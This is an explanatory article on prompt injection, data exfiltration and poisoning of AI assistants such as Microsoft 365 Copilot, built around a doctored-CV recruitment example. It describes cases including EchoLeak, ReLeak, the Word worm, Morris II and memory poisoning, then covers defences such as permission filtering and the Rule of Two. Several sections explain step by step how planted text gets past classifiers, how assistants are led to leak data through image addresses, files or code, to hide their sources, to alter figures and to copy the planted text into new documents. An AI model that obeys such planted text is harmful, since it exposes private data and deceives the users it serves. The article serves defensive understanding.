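Suppose the hidden instruction in the doctored CV is to collect other applicants' phone numbers and put them in the web address of an image. A recruiter asks the assistant who has run a payroll team. The assistant answers and adds the image, and the recruiter's browser tries to load it from a server the applicant controls. The phone numbers reach that server as part of the address. The recruiter sees an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image underneath.

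### The three ingredients

A leak like this needs an assistant that reads text from outsiders, can reach private data and has a way to send data out. In a comment on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the leak. An assistant that reads CVs and interviewers' notes and can only display plain text may still mislead the recruiter, but it can't send the notes to the applicant.

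The route by which data leaves the system is the easiest part of the leak to miss, because few people think of displaying an image as sending data. To load an image, a browser requests a particular address from a server. Whoever runs the server can record that address and read any text in it, even if no image exists there. Security researchers call moving data out of a system in this way exfiltration. A link sends data the same way if the user clicks it, and an assistant that can open web pages, save files or run code has other ways to send data out.

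Ordinary permissions don't prevent this. When the assistant searches on a recruiter's behalf, it uses the recruiter's access rights, which cover every applicant's file, so each search passes the access check. The applicant has no account in the system, but the assistant carries out the applicant's instruction with the recruiter's rights. The check verifies whose account is making a request, not who wrote the text that led to it. Narrower rights would still reduce the damage, since if the recruiter can open the files for only one vacancy, the assistant can't expose the others.

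### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for a company's staff, searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, much as the recruitment assistant searches its sources. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot, called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's account of the attack.

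The attack started with an email to an employee. Microsoft used a classifier to stop planted instructions before they reached the model, but the researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, with no mention of AI. The email looked like ordinary office guidance, so it did not need hidden text.

The email then had to come up in a search. A single passage matches only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers wrote one long email that the software would cut into many passages. Each passage began with a different office topic, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave, and repeated the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

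The team had considered a more technical version that used small spelling changes to spread copies of the same text across the range of possible embeddings. With one OpenAI embedding model, these changes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, less than the similarity between two phrases about unrelated subjects. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and the topic headings worked well enough for their demonstration. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

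Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions directed it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window. That could include the earlier conversation, any messages and files Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. How much was at risk depended partly on the employee's request. A question about a pay review would have brought salaries into the context window, but one about a meeting room might have exposed very little.

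The researchers needed several steps to get the data out. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them, so data could leak if the employee clicked the link. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. Microsoft had restricted images to an approved list of sites, so the browser blocked direct requests to the attacker's server.

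The approved list included some Microsoft services that could fetch content from other sites. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but one in Teams needed no invitation. In the finished attack, the browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request, including the private data, to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot never to mention the email as a source.

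EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim did not have to open or click anything the attacker sent, but the victim did have to use Copilot. In their case study, *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that an employee occasionally asks Copilot to summarise emails or find information about a project. This assumption is easily met at a company that has paid for the product.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. An email from outside the company should not affect what happens to internal files, but Copilot placed both in the same context window, where the model could combine them.

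### How serious it was

Microsoft rated EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3 out of 10, or critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, or high. Both scores describe the flaw before Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Customers did not have to install anything, and Ravia believes that no setting available to their administrators could have blocked the attack earlier.

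Nobody has reported a real theft using EchoLeak. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the researchers knew of none. Microsoft was better able to check, because the requests in the final version of the attack passed through its Teams service. An affected employee would have had little to report, since the answer did not cite the email and any sign of the leak would have looked like a broken image.

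Researchers had demonstrated similar attacks before EchoLeak. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat follow instructions planted in a web page, and Willison had already seen the same basic method of theft in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. According to Ravia, earlier demonstrations required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or greatly limited what the attacker could take. EchoLeak had neither restriction, and it worked in a product that thousands of businesses used.

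### The later cases

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. A planted email led the agent to collect personal details from the mailbox and open a web address containing them. The agent opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so the data did not pass through the user's browser or the employer's network. A browser's list of approved image sites cannot block such a request, and a company that monitors only its own network would not see it.

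SearchLeak, an attack from June 2026, required an employee to click one link. The click made Copilot's enterprise search run the attacker's request without the employee typing anything. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, reports that researchers at the security company Varonis could steal emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes this way. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so an employee who checked its domain would have found nothing suspicious.

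Copilot cleaned its answers before displaying them, but the browser requested the image before the cleaning took effect. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then passed the request to the attacker's server. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Varonis called the flaw critical, Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click, and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the basis that no user interaction was necessary. Microsoft's reasoning seems sounder on that point because the attack did require a click, although needing one click on a genuine Microsoft link is not much protection.

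Varonis also found CoSnitch, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers asked Copilot why each time it refused a request, and used its explanations to work out how its safeguards operated. They eventually built a link that ran an attacker's prompt as soon as someone clicked it.

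CoSnitch could expose only what the victim had told Copilot, unless the victim had connected other accounts. If Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar were connected, it could reach those too. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8 and fixed it about eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025. CoSnitch could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory through a web page, a method the next section covers.

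In SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the link delivers the attacker's request, so the leak can start without a poisoned document. ChatMate, from August 2026, is closer to the doctored CV because it starts with a malicious document. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a user asking Copilot about such a document, which then opens a live channel to the attacker. The attacker can send further prompts, read the answers and use them to decide what to ask next, which isn't possible with a fixed instruction in a CV. For example, an applicant could first find out who else had applied and then ask for the interview notes on the strongest rival.

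ReLeak came from the EchoLeak team, which had joined Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published on 3 December, presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, all three began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary work question. They differed in how the data left:

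- **Images:** Copilot put confidential data in an image's address. When the browser loaded the image, Bing fetched the address and so passed the data to the attacker.
- **Saved files:** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's own background processing later followed the link, so nobody had to open the file.
- **Code:** Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around that restriction and sent the data straight to an outside server.

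Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. It rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) confirms the dates and adds that Cato knows of no real attacks.

| Case | Entry point | User action | Data reachable | Way out | Fixed | Known victims |
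|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Ordinary Copilot request | Anything in the context window | Image request passed on by Teams | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Request to research the mailbox | Connected Gmail account | Web request from OpenAI's servers | By September 2025 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | One click | Emails, login codes, meetings, files | Image request passed on by Bing | By June 2026 | None reported |
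| CoSnitch | Link to Copilot | One click | Copilot chats, connected mail, files and calendar | Request to the attacker's server | August 2026 | Varonis found none |
| ReLeak | Email | Ordinary Copilot request | Work emails, chats and files | Image via Bing, saved file, or code | September to November 2026 | None known to Cato |

The table covers flaws that researchers found and reported, so it cannot show how often criminals have tried the same attacks. The last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these attacks leave few traces for a victim to notice, and the companies that reported no victims may not have had complete records to search.

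### Whether Microsoft has made progress

The ReLeak researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They argue that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against planted prompts blocked none of the three attacks. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because Cato sells security products for AI systems.

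In its advisory, Microsoft addresses the individual flaws and tells customers they need to take no action because it has already fixed them on its own servers. It did so before the researchers published. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to fix the code flaw and around three months or slightly longer to fix the image and file flaws. All three fixes were faster than the eight months for CoSnitch, and the image and file fixes took about as long as the four months for EchoLeak.

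Bing's history supports the researchers' complaint. The list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. In June 2026, Varonis showed that an attacker could use Bing to pass stolen data to another server, and Cato then found a route through Bing that stayed open until November. The two attacks may have used different Bing functions, but their routes were similar enough that Microsoft could have looked for variants after the first report.

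The other two ReLeak routes used features that make Copilot more useful: creating files and running code. Blocking outside images in chat answers would not have stopped either route. A company that lets an assistant create files or run code also has to check where those files and programs can send data. Faisal makes the same point about Copilot's new features in general.

These cases do not show that Copilot is as easy to attack now as it was in early 2025. Each shows that at least one attack worked, and a team that searches for months and publishes its successes will report only failures of the defences. Comparing how often attacks succeed when testers apply the same effort to each version would measure progress better, but no such series of results exists for Copilot.

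### Extracting records by asking for them

Someone who can question a retrieval system may be able to get records out without planting anything. In data extraction, they use the system's answers to reconstruct the text in its store. In membership inference, they try to find out whether the store contains a particular document. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented systems, lists both among the main attacks.

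To extract records, an attacker asks about a subject so that the retriever fetches passages on it, as it normally would, and also asks the model to repeat those passages word for word. The attacker can then use names or subjects from each reply to form the next question, gradually copying parts of the store that no single question would return.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested this on customised versions of ChatGPT, which people can build by uploading their own files. All 25 randomly selected systems leaked stored text within two questions. With 100 questions, the researchers recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a collection of about 1.57 million words. The 3% was the larger leak, at roughly 47,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the book. If a recruitment store leaked the same amount of text per question, a larger archive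 would lose a smaller share of its records but expose just as many people.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be more likely to refuse an obvious request to copy their sources. But refusing every such request would hinder recruiters, who have good reasons to ask for the exact wording of a reference. A patient attacker can also ask for facts one at a time. Each question would then look like ordinary use, and only the number of questions or the range of people covered might seem odd.

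Permissions help much more here than they do against a planted instruction. If the retriever searches only the documents that the questioner may open, that person learns nothing new from extraction, although it may let them copy the documents faster. The danger is greatest when the software searches the whole store through a single account with broad rights and relies on the model to withhold what a user should not see. For example, if the company connected a public careers chatbot to the same index as the recruitment assistant, an applicant could ask for other people's CVs directly, without hidden text.

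Membership inference reveals less text but can still cause harm. The attacker must already know something about a document, such as details from an old copy of a CV, and uses those details to test whether the system's answers depend on having that document. An employer who learned this way that a worker's CV was in another company's recruitment store would know that the worker was looking for a new job.

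*Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system holds a particular document by asking natural-sounding questions that the system could answer only if it did. Testing one document took about 30 questions and cost less than two cents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method correctly identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier methods did. Simple detectors also flagged its questions much less often, because the questions resemble an ordinary user's.

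The false-alarm rate matters because most of the people an attacker might check will not be in the store. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 workers, of whom 20 have applied to the company, using a method that finds half of the real applicants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 10 real applicants and about 10 of the other 980 workers. About half of the people flagged would therefore never have applied, and the employer might treat them as disloyal.

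The questions people ask a system can leak too. Bodea and colleagues define prompt extraction as reconstructing a user's prompts from how the system behaves or responds. A recruiter who asks whether an applicant's career break was due to illness puts sensitive information in the question itself, even if no stored document mentions it. Protecting the index would not protect that question if the system kept it in a shared conversation history.

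The review also found that few papers state exactly which kind of leakage their protections are meant to prevent. This matters because the stage at which data is protected affects what else still works. Removing names before indexing limits what anyone can extract, but a recruiter could no longer search for an applicant by name. Removing them after retrieval keeps the search working but leaves the names in the store. Bodea and colleagues found many more proposed protections than mature ones.

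Refusals can also leak information. If the assistant replies "I can't discuss this applicant" about people with records in the store and "I have no information" about everyone else, the wording reveals who has applied. Using the same reply for both prevents this, but a recruiter who mistypes a name then cannot tell whether the file is missing or restricted.

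## How poisoning spreads through documents, memories and agents

Even if the recruiter finds the hidden text and deletes the doctored CV, copies of the text may remain. The assistant may already have used the CV to draft a shortlist, and the hidden text may have included an instruction to copy itself into anything the assistant wrote. The shortlist would then be a carrier document too. If a manager gives the shortlist to the assistant as background for an interview plan, the plan could become a third carrier, even though the manager has never seen the CV.

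Planted text can spread in four ways. An assistant can copy it into new documents, or save it in a long-term memory that affects later conversations. Agents can pass it to one another in messages and files. These copies can remain after the source is deleted. If several teams or customers share an index, a planted passage in it can also reach all of them without being copied.

### The Word worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that plain text can do something similar in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. He published the attack in *Context Collapse, Part 3* on his blog, En Klype Salt, in July 2026.

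In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, Copilot again changes figures and copies the instructions. The attack can then continue without the original file or any further action by the attacker.

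According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the instructions were in white eight-point type. Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so the model received the instructions as ordinary text. The instruction to copy and hide the text was disguised as a rule for tracking sources. The text spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while the infected file is among the sources.

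Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack before Måløy published it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 3 April | First mitigation, with a new editing mode called Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | The original wording no longer works, but a new version that alters financial figures does |
| 14 July | Second mitigation, an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
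| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with no robust fix available |

Måløy had given Microsoft 90 days and extended the period twice, to 144 days. He argues that companies cannot reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about, and that keeping quiet would not have protected them. He described the mechanism but withheld the wording of his prompts. Withholding it helps defenders only modestly, because a capable attacker could write new prompts from the description. But researchers had already published both hidden text and self-copying prompts, so silence would not have kept the idea secret.

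He also doubts that a better model can solve the problem. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. A second model to check the first only gives the attacker another model to mislead. The argument is strong against checks that rely on a model's judgement, but it does not apply to ordinary software that removes white text before any model reads the file. Such software would have stopped the hidden version of this attack, but not a version in visible type.

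Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted and to review both the sources they give Copilot and the drafts it returns. A careful reviewer could notice a wrong figure but would probably miss white text on a white page. Microsoft gave The Next Web's readers similar advice and cited several layers of defence against malicious instructions.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public fix for the whole class of attack. Microsoft can change Copilot on its own servers, so particular wordings of the attack may have stopped working. Its fixes for the ReLeak flaws between September and November closed routes for sending data out, but the Word worm does not need those routes. The worm is known to have spread only in Måløy's tests. Those tests show that the attack survived two mitigations, but not how often it would work in an ordinary office.

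### Morris II, the earlier laboratory worm

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had already built a worm that spread between email assistants (*Here Comes The AI Worm*, 2024). They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. The worm's text had three parts: a passage to get the model to comply, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the reply, and an instruction to add private information from other emails. When a user sent the reply, the recipient's assistant stored it where a later search could retrieve it. The stolen information went to whoever received the emails, not to the attacker.

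The team tested the worm only on its own assistant, using 100 emails from each of 20 employees in the Enron archive. They added the worm to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 emails. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as context, about 20% of its replies and expanded drafts included an exact copy of the worm and disclosed private information. The team therefore expected the worm to infect one new mailbox for every five emails. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone.

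That estimate depends heavily on the small mailboxes. The search returned twenty emails, about a fifth of the store, so a randomly chosen email would have come up about a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the same search would return only 0.2% of them. The worm also wasn't especially easy to find. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found a version that opened with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, slightly more than the 70% expected by chance. A version that opened with greetings came up only 19.5% of the time.

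The worm often kept spreading once it was retrieved. The team passed it along chains of 20 employees, supplying it to the model at each step. It copied itself and extracted data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying it almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's copying rate fell to 64%.

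These models are old, but the attack was not specific to them. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced it on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, again in a laboratory test.

Cohen and colleagues proposed a defence called the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's input with its output. A worm has to copy itself, so a long match is suspicious whatever its content. In their tests, the defence caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. An office that writes 1,000 emails a day with an assistant would get about 15 false alarms a day. The rate could be higher for reports, because people often want an assistant to copy whole passages from a source.

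### Poisoned memories

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation and add the relevant ones to the context window in later conversations. A recruiter who prefers short answers, for example, only has to say so once. But if an assistant saves text that was planted in a document, that text can influence later conversations in which nobody has opened the document.

*MemoryDojo* gives the example of an email claiming that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference could also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

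The benchmark follows such text through three steps. Before each task, software retrieves relevant memories. The model then does the task, and afterwards the software writes a record of it to memory. The researchers add planted text to one tool result, such as an email the agent has opened, and change nothing after that. They check whether the text ends up in memory word for word, reworded, in part or not at all.

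They also distinguish two ways the text can return. In persistence, the software retrieves the original poisoned entry. In propagation, it retrieves a new or altered entry that the agent produced in a later task, perhaps by recording that it had forwarded an invoice. Deleting the original entry stops persistence but leaves the later entries in place.

The benchmark tests five memory systems on 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks. All five were vulnerable, but the effects varied substantially. When the researchers had another model rewrite the planted text to suit each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%. They measured both the share of sequences in which the attack ever worked again and the share of later tasks it affected. An instruction that worked in one of 20 later tasks would score 100% on the first measure and 5% on the second, so a company comparing memory systems needs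 both.

*AgentPoison* (2024) applies the trigger method described earlier to agents' memories as well as document stores. The attack tunes the trigger so that questions containing it have embeddings in a small, separate region, where the planted records are the closest match. It required no model training, and the researchers tested it on three kinds of agent.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed the complete sequence in a commercial product. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he describes a document that looks like a biography of Albert Einstein. A user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it and gets a normal summary, followed by a question about whether it was helpful. When the user replies, a hidden instruction makes Copilot save a false preference to its memory. Waiting for the reply helped the attack get past Copilot's safeguards, because the memory change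 then followed a message from the user.

The false preference told Copilot how to handle passwords and codes. Whenever the user later pasted one into any conversation, Copilot displayed a small web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server and included the secret in the font's address. Microsoft reported fixing the memory flaw in December 2025 and the leak through fonts in March 2026. Copilot did show "Memory updated" in small type, but a user who had just answered a harmless question had little reason to check what had changed.

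Måløy had also found a way to poison Copilot's memory, which he described in the first part of his series. That attack no longer worked when he published the third part, but the Word worm still did. CoSnitch, the one-click Copilot flaw, used the same memory feature, and the United Nations University (UNU) calls this the most concerning part of the CoSnitch attack.

In its June 2026 guidance on AI memory, Microsoft (2026) credits Rehberger, Måløy and Gal Zror. It describes classifiers that remove malicious text before Copilot saves a memory, and a check that each explicit change to memory matches what the user asked for. Copilot also records memory updates in the customer's audit logs. Rehberger had criticised Microsoft because its April documentation still said that memory actions produced no log entries. Security teams can now see when a memory changed, but Microsoft describes a full trace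 from the source document to later answers as a goal.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants. In a February report on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

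Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such requests from 31 companies. The companies all appeared to be legitimate businesses. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some website owners could add the button with a ready-made plugin. A recruitment agency could use the same method to make a recruiter's assistant favour its candidates.

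The report counts attempts and doesn't measure whether they changed any recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The links also work only if a user clicks them, which makes them less insidious than a poisoned document. Still, these attempts, made for ordinary marketing, are the clearest signs that memory poisoning is being tried outside demonstrations.

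Users can look through an assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That works for an entry that names an unfamiliar company, but less well for a plausible one, such as a preference for job applicants with a particular payroll certificate. A recruiter may assume she once expressed that preference.

### Spread between agents

When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input. In the Enron mailbox test described earlier, agents working together ran an attacker's code far more often than a single agent did, probably because the request seemed to come from a trusted agent. Agents that trust each other in this way can also pass planted text from one to the next.

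*AgentWorm* (2026) shows how planted text can spread between agents that read one another's messages. The text makes an agent save the planted instructions in a file that it loads at the start of every session, and repeat them in its ordinary replies. Any agent that reads those replies can be infected the same way. Restarting an infected agent doesn't remove the instructions, because it loads the file again.

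*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the method to agents built with different software. Its worm survives restarts through files that agents reload automatically, and needs no user action or further contact with the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes another demonstration, AgentHopper, in which the text spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. Repositories suit this purpose because developers routinely copy them and coding assistants read them for guidance.

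Office agents have similar files called "skills", which are saved instructions for recurring tasks. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration of skill poisoning in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. In the scenario, a finance chief has the agent summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning, without the IT department's knowledge. In a case like that, the company's security team would not know which outside text the agent was reading.

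All of these agent attacks were research demonstrations. They show that an agent can pass instructions on and reload them, but not how far a worm would spread between companies with different permissions, software and habits.

### Shared memories and indexes

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack by someone who can only ask the agent questions. It targets agents that save past questions, and the reasoning used to answer them, as examples for later use and share those examples among all users. The attacker asks questions containing hints that lead the agent to write false reasoning, which the agent saves. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the hints until the agent produces the false reasoning without them. The saved record then looks like any other successful example, and the agent may follow it when another user asks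 something similar.

The attack was highly successful in experiments with several agents, but it depends on users sharing a memory. If the recruitment assistant keeps a separate memory for each recruiter, one recruiter's questions cannot poison another recruiter's memory, but the recruiters would no longer benefit from each other's corrections.

A shared index has a similar weakness, even if the assistant saves nothing. Once the doctored CV is in the index, every recruiter and manager whose search returns the hidden text is exposed. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes more generally that an attack can reach many systems through common distribution, without spreading from one to the next. A company that looks only for worm-like copying could miss such an attack.

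Copies increase the risk in a shared index because each one can take up a place in the search results. If the assistant saves two summaries that repeat the payroll claim, a later search may return three passages that make the same claim. In the PoisonedRAG tests, attacks succeeded much more often with three planted passages among the results than with one. A voting defence could also count the three passages as three votes, although they all come from one CV.

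The exposure is wider if a software supplier keeps several employers' documents in one index. In its June guidance, Microsoft recommends enforcing the separation between customers with software outside the model rather than with an instruction to the model. That would keep a CV sent to one company from reaching another.

Researchers have studied how to attack stored knowledge more than how to protect it. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack studies mainly targeted the knowledge store, including agent memories, while only four of 56 defence studies focused mainly on defending it.

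### When the number of carriers grows

A simple calculation shows what determines whether copied text spreads or dies out:

new carriers per carrier = reuses × chance the text is obeyed × chance it is copied and saved

Suppose, as an illustration, that staff give each carrier to the assistant six times before someone withdraws it. The model follows the planted text 30% of the time, and 60% of those cases end with a saved document that contains the text. Each carrier then produces an average of 6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.08 new carriers. Because this is above 1, the number of carriers grows on average. After ten rounds of copying, there would have been about 17 carriers, including the original CV.

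A planted document can fail to spread even when poisoning grows on average. Each reuse in this example has an 18% chance of creating a new carrier. If the reuses are independent, there is a 30% chance that none of the six creates a carrier, and about an 83% chance that the chain eventually dies out by itself. An attacker can improve the odds by planting more documents. With ten separate chains, the chance that at least one keeps going is about 85%.

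Halving any one of the three factors reduces the result to 0.54. A single planted document would then lead to about two carriers on average, including itself, before the chain ended. The controls for each factor have different costs:

| Factor | Controls that lower it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses | Withdraw carriers sooner; draft from original documents instead of the assistant's own summaries | Staff lose some useful summaries |
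| Chance the text is obeyed | Remove hidden text before the model reads a file; use a model that resists planted instructions | Visible instructions and new wordings can still work |
| Chance it is copied and saved | Check drafts for hidden text and long copied passages; ask users to approve new memories | False alarms, and users who approve without reading |

To withdraw the carriers, a company has to find the copies as well as the CV, using the governance measures discussed later. It could estimate the number of reuses from its own logs and test the other two factors with harmless planted text. The figures in this example do not come from such a test. The combined 18% happens to be close to the 20% measured for Morris II, but the Morris II figure also included the chance of retrieval in a very small mailbox.

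Calculating each route separately can make poisoning look contained when it is still spreading. If each carrier document leads on average to 0.6 new carrier documents and 0.5 poisoned memories, and each poisoned memory leads to 0.6 new memories and 0.5 documents, either route would die out alone. With both routes active, each carrier produces an average of 1.1 new ones, so the poisoning keeps spreading. In a similar example with two classes of agent, Matsuoka gets 1.092, which falls to 0.381 when the agents are isolated from outside contact and limited in what they can store. The inputs to both examples are invented, so they illustrate how the routes interact but don't measure the size of the risk.

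False claims can spread without any command. A summary of the doctored CV may repeat the false claim that the applicant ran a payroll team for five years simply because the recruiter asked about payroll experience. For false claims, the second factor in the formula is therefore the chance that the assistant includes the claim, and defences against planted instructions do little to lower that chance. The claim is also visible in the summary, so checking drafts for hidden text would not catch it.

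## Limiting what a misled assistant can reach and send

Some planted instructions will get past every filter, and the model will follow them. If that happens with the doctored CV, the damage depends on which records the assistant can reach and what it can do with them. Ordinary software can limit both. It applies fixed rules and doesn't interpret the CV, so clever wording has no effect on it.

### Which records a search can return

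Indexing software can store each passage with a list of the people allowed to open the document it came from. When a recruiter asks a question, the retriever drops every passage the recruiter isn't allowed to open and ranks the rest. A dropped passage never enters the context window, so no instruction in a CV can make the model reveal it.

As the leaks described earlier showed, this filter doesn't stop a planted instruction from misusing files the recruiter is allowed to open. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in a booking assistant, where an instruction in someone else's calendar invitation can take over the assistant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions a user has authorised.

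The company can also limit searches by task. Suppose a recruiter handles ten vacancies with 40 applicants each. Her access rights cover all 400 files, but if she opens the assistant from one vacancy's page, the software can restrict the search to that vacancy's 40. If the assistant then obeyed an applicant's hidden instruction, it could expose 40 people instead of 400. Those 40 would still include the applicant's direct rivals, whose files the applicant has most reason to want.

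*ToolFence* (2026) applies the same idea to actions. For each task, software issues a permission that specifies the tool, its effect, the allowed inputs and a budget, and then checks every call against it. Because the permission is not part of any text the model reads, a poisoned memory that the recruiter approved an email last week cannot authorise a call.

### What can leave

The company can close the image route by stopping the chat window from loading outside images. Links are also a risk, because harmless-looking link text can hide an attacker's address. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Dingeto and Leeney recommend removing link formatting from retrieved text before the model summarises it, and showing web addresses as plain text. A recruiter could still paste a harmful address into a browser, but she would see it first.

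An assistant that can open web pages needs a rule for which addresses it may request. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests allowing only addresses that came from trusted sources and refusing any that the assistant built itself. Leaking phone numbers in an address requires the assistant to build a new address, so the rule blocks the leak whatever the injected instruction says. A list of approved sites is weaker if any site on it forwards requests, and it may not cover files the assistant creates or code it runs, as the attacks on Copilot showed.

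If the assistant could email only colleagues, it could not send the notes straight to the applicant. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an internal message can also do harm, for example by asking a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert. A hiring manager might trust an email in the recruiter's name that praises the applicant. The restriction would also prevent the assistant from inviting applicants to interviews. The company could make an exception for invitations that go to the address in the application record and use a fixed template, which leaves no room for stolen text.

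### Asking a person to confirm

Software can also pause before an email goes out and ask the recruiter to approve it. The approval has to be a record that the model can't write. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text saying that the recruiter had agreed. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested such a check with 30 harmful scenarios, each in 12 wordings. The model proposed the harmful action in about half of the tests, but the check blocked all of these actions and let all 20 legitimate tasks through. A written warning to the model also stopped every attack, but it blocked all 20 legitimate tasks.

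Yin's test shows that planted text can't fake a click, but no human approver took part, so it doesn't show that a recruiter would refuse a plausible request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even an alert person may miss data encoded in a draft's invisible characters, so the approval screen should reveal those characters and show the recipient's full address. The company should also ask for approval rarely, because a recruiter who approves dozens of routine invitations every day will probably approve a harmful one just as quickly.

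### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule combines these limits. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers changes such as deleting a file, which can do harm even if no data leaves. The recruitment assistant could follow it in several ways:

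| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the recruiter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It drafts job offers from personnel records and checked staff notes | Help with CVs and outside email |
| Private data | It reads one CV, with no access to other files, and researches the applicant's portfolio online | Comparison with other applicants |
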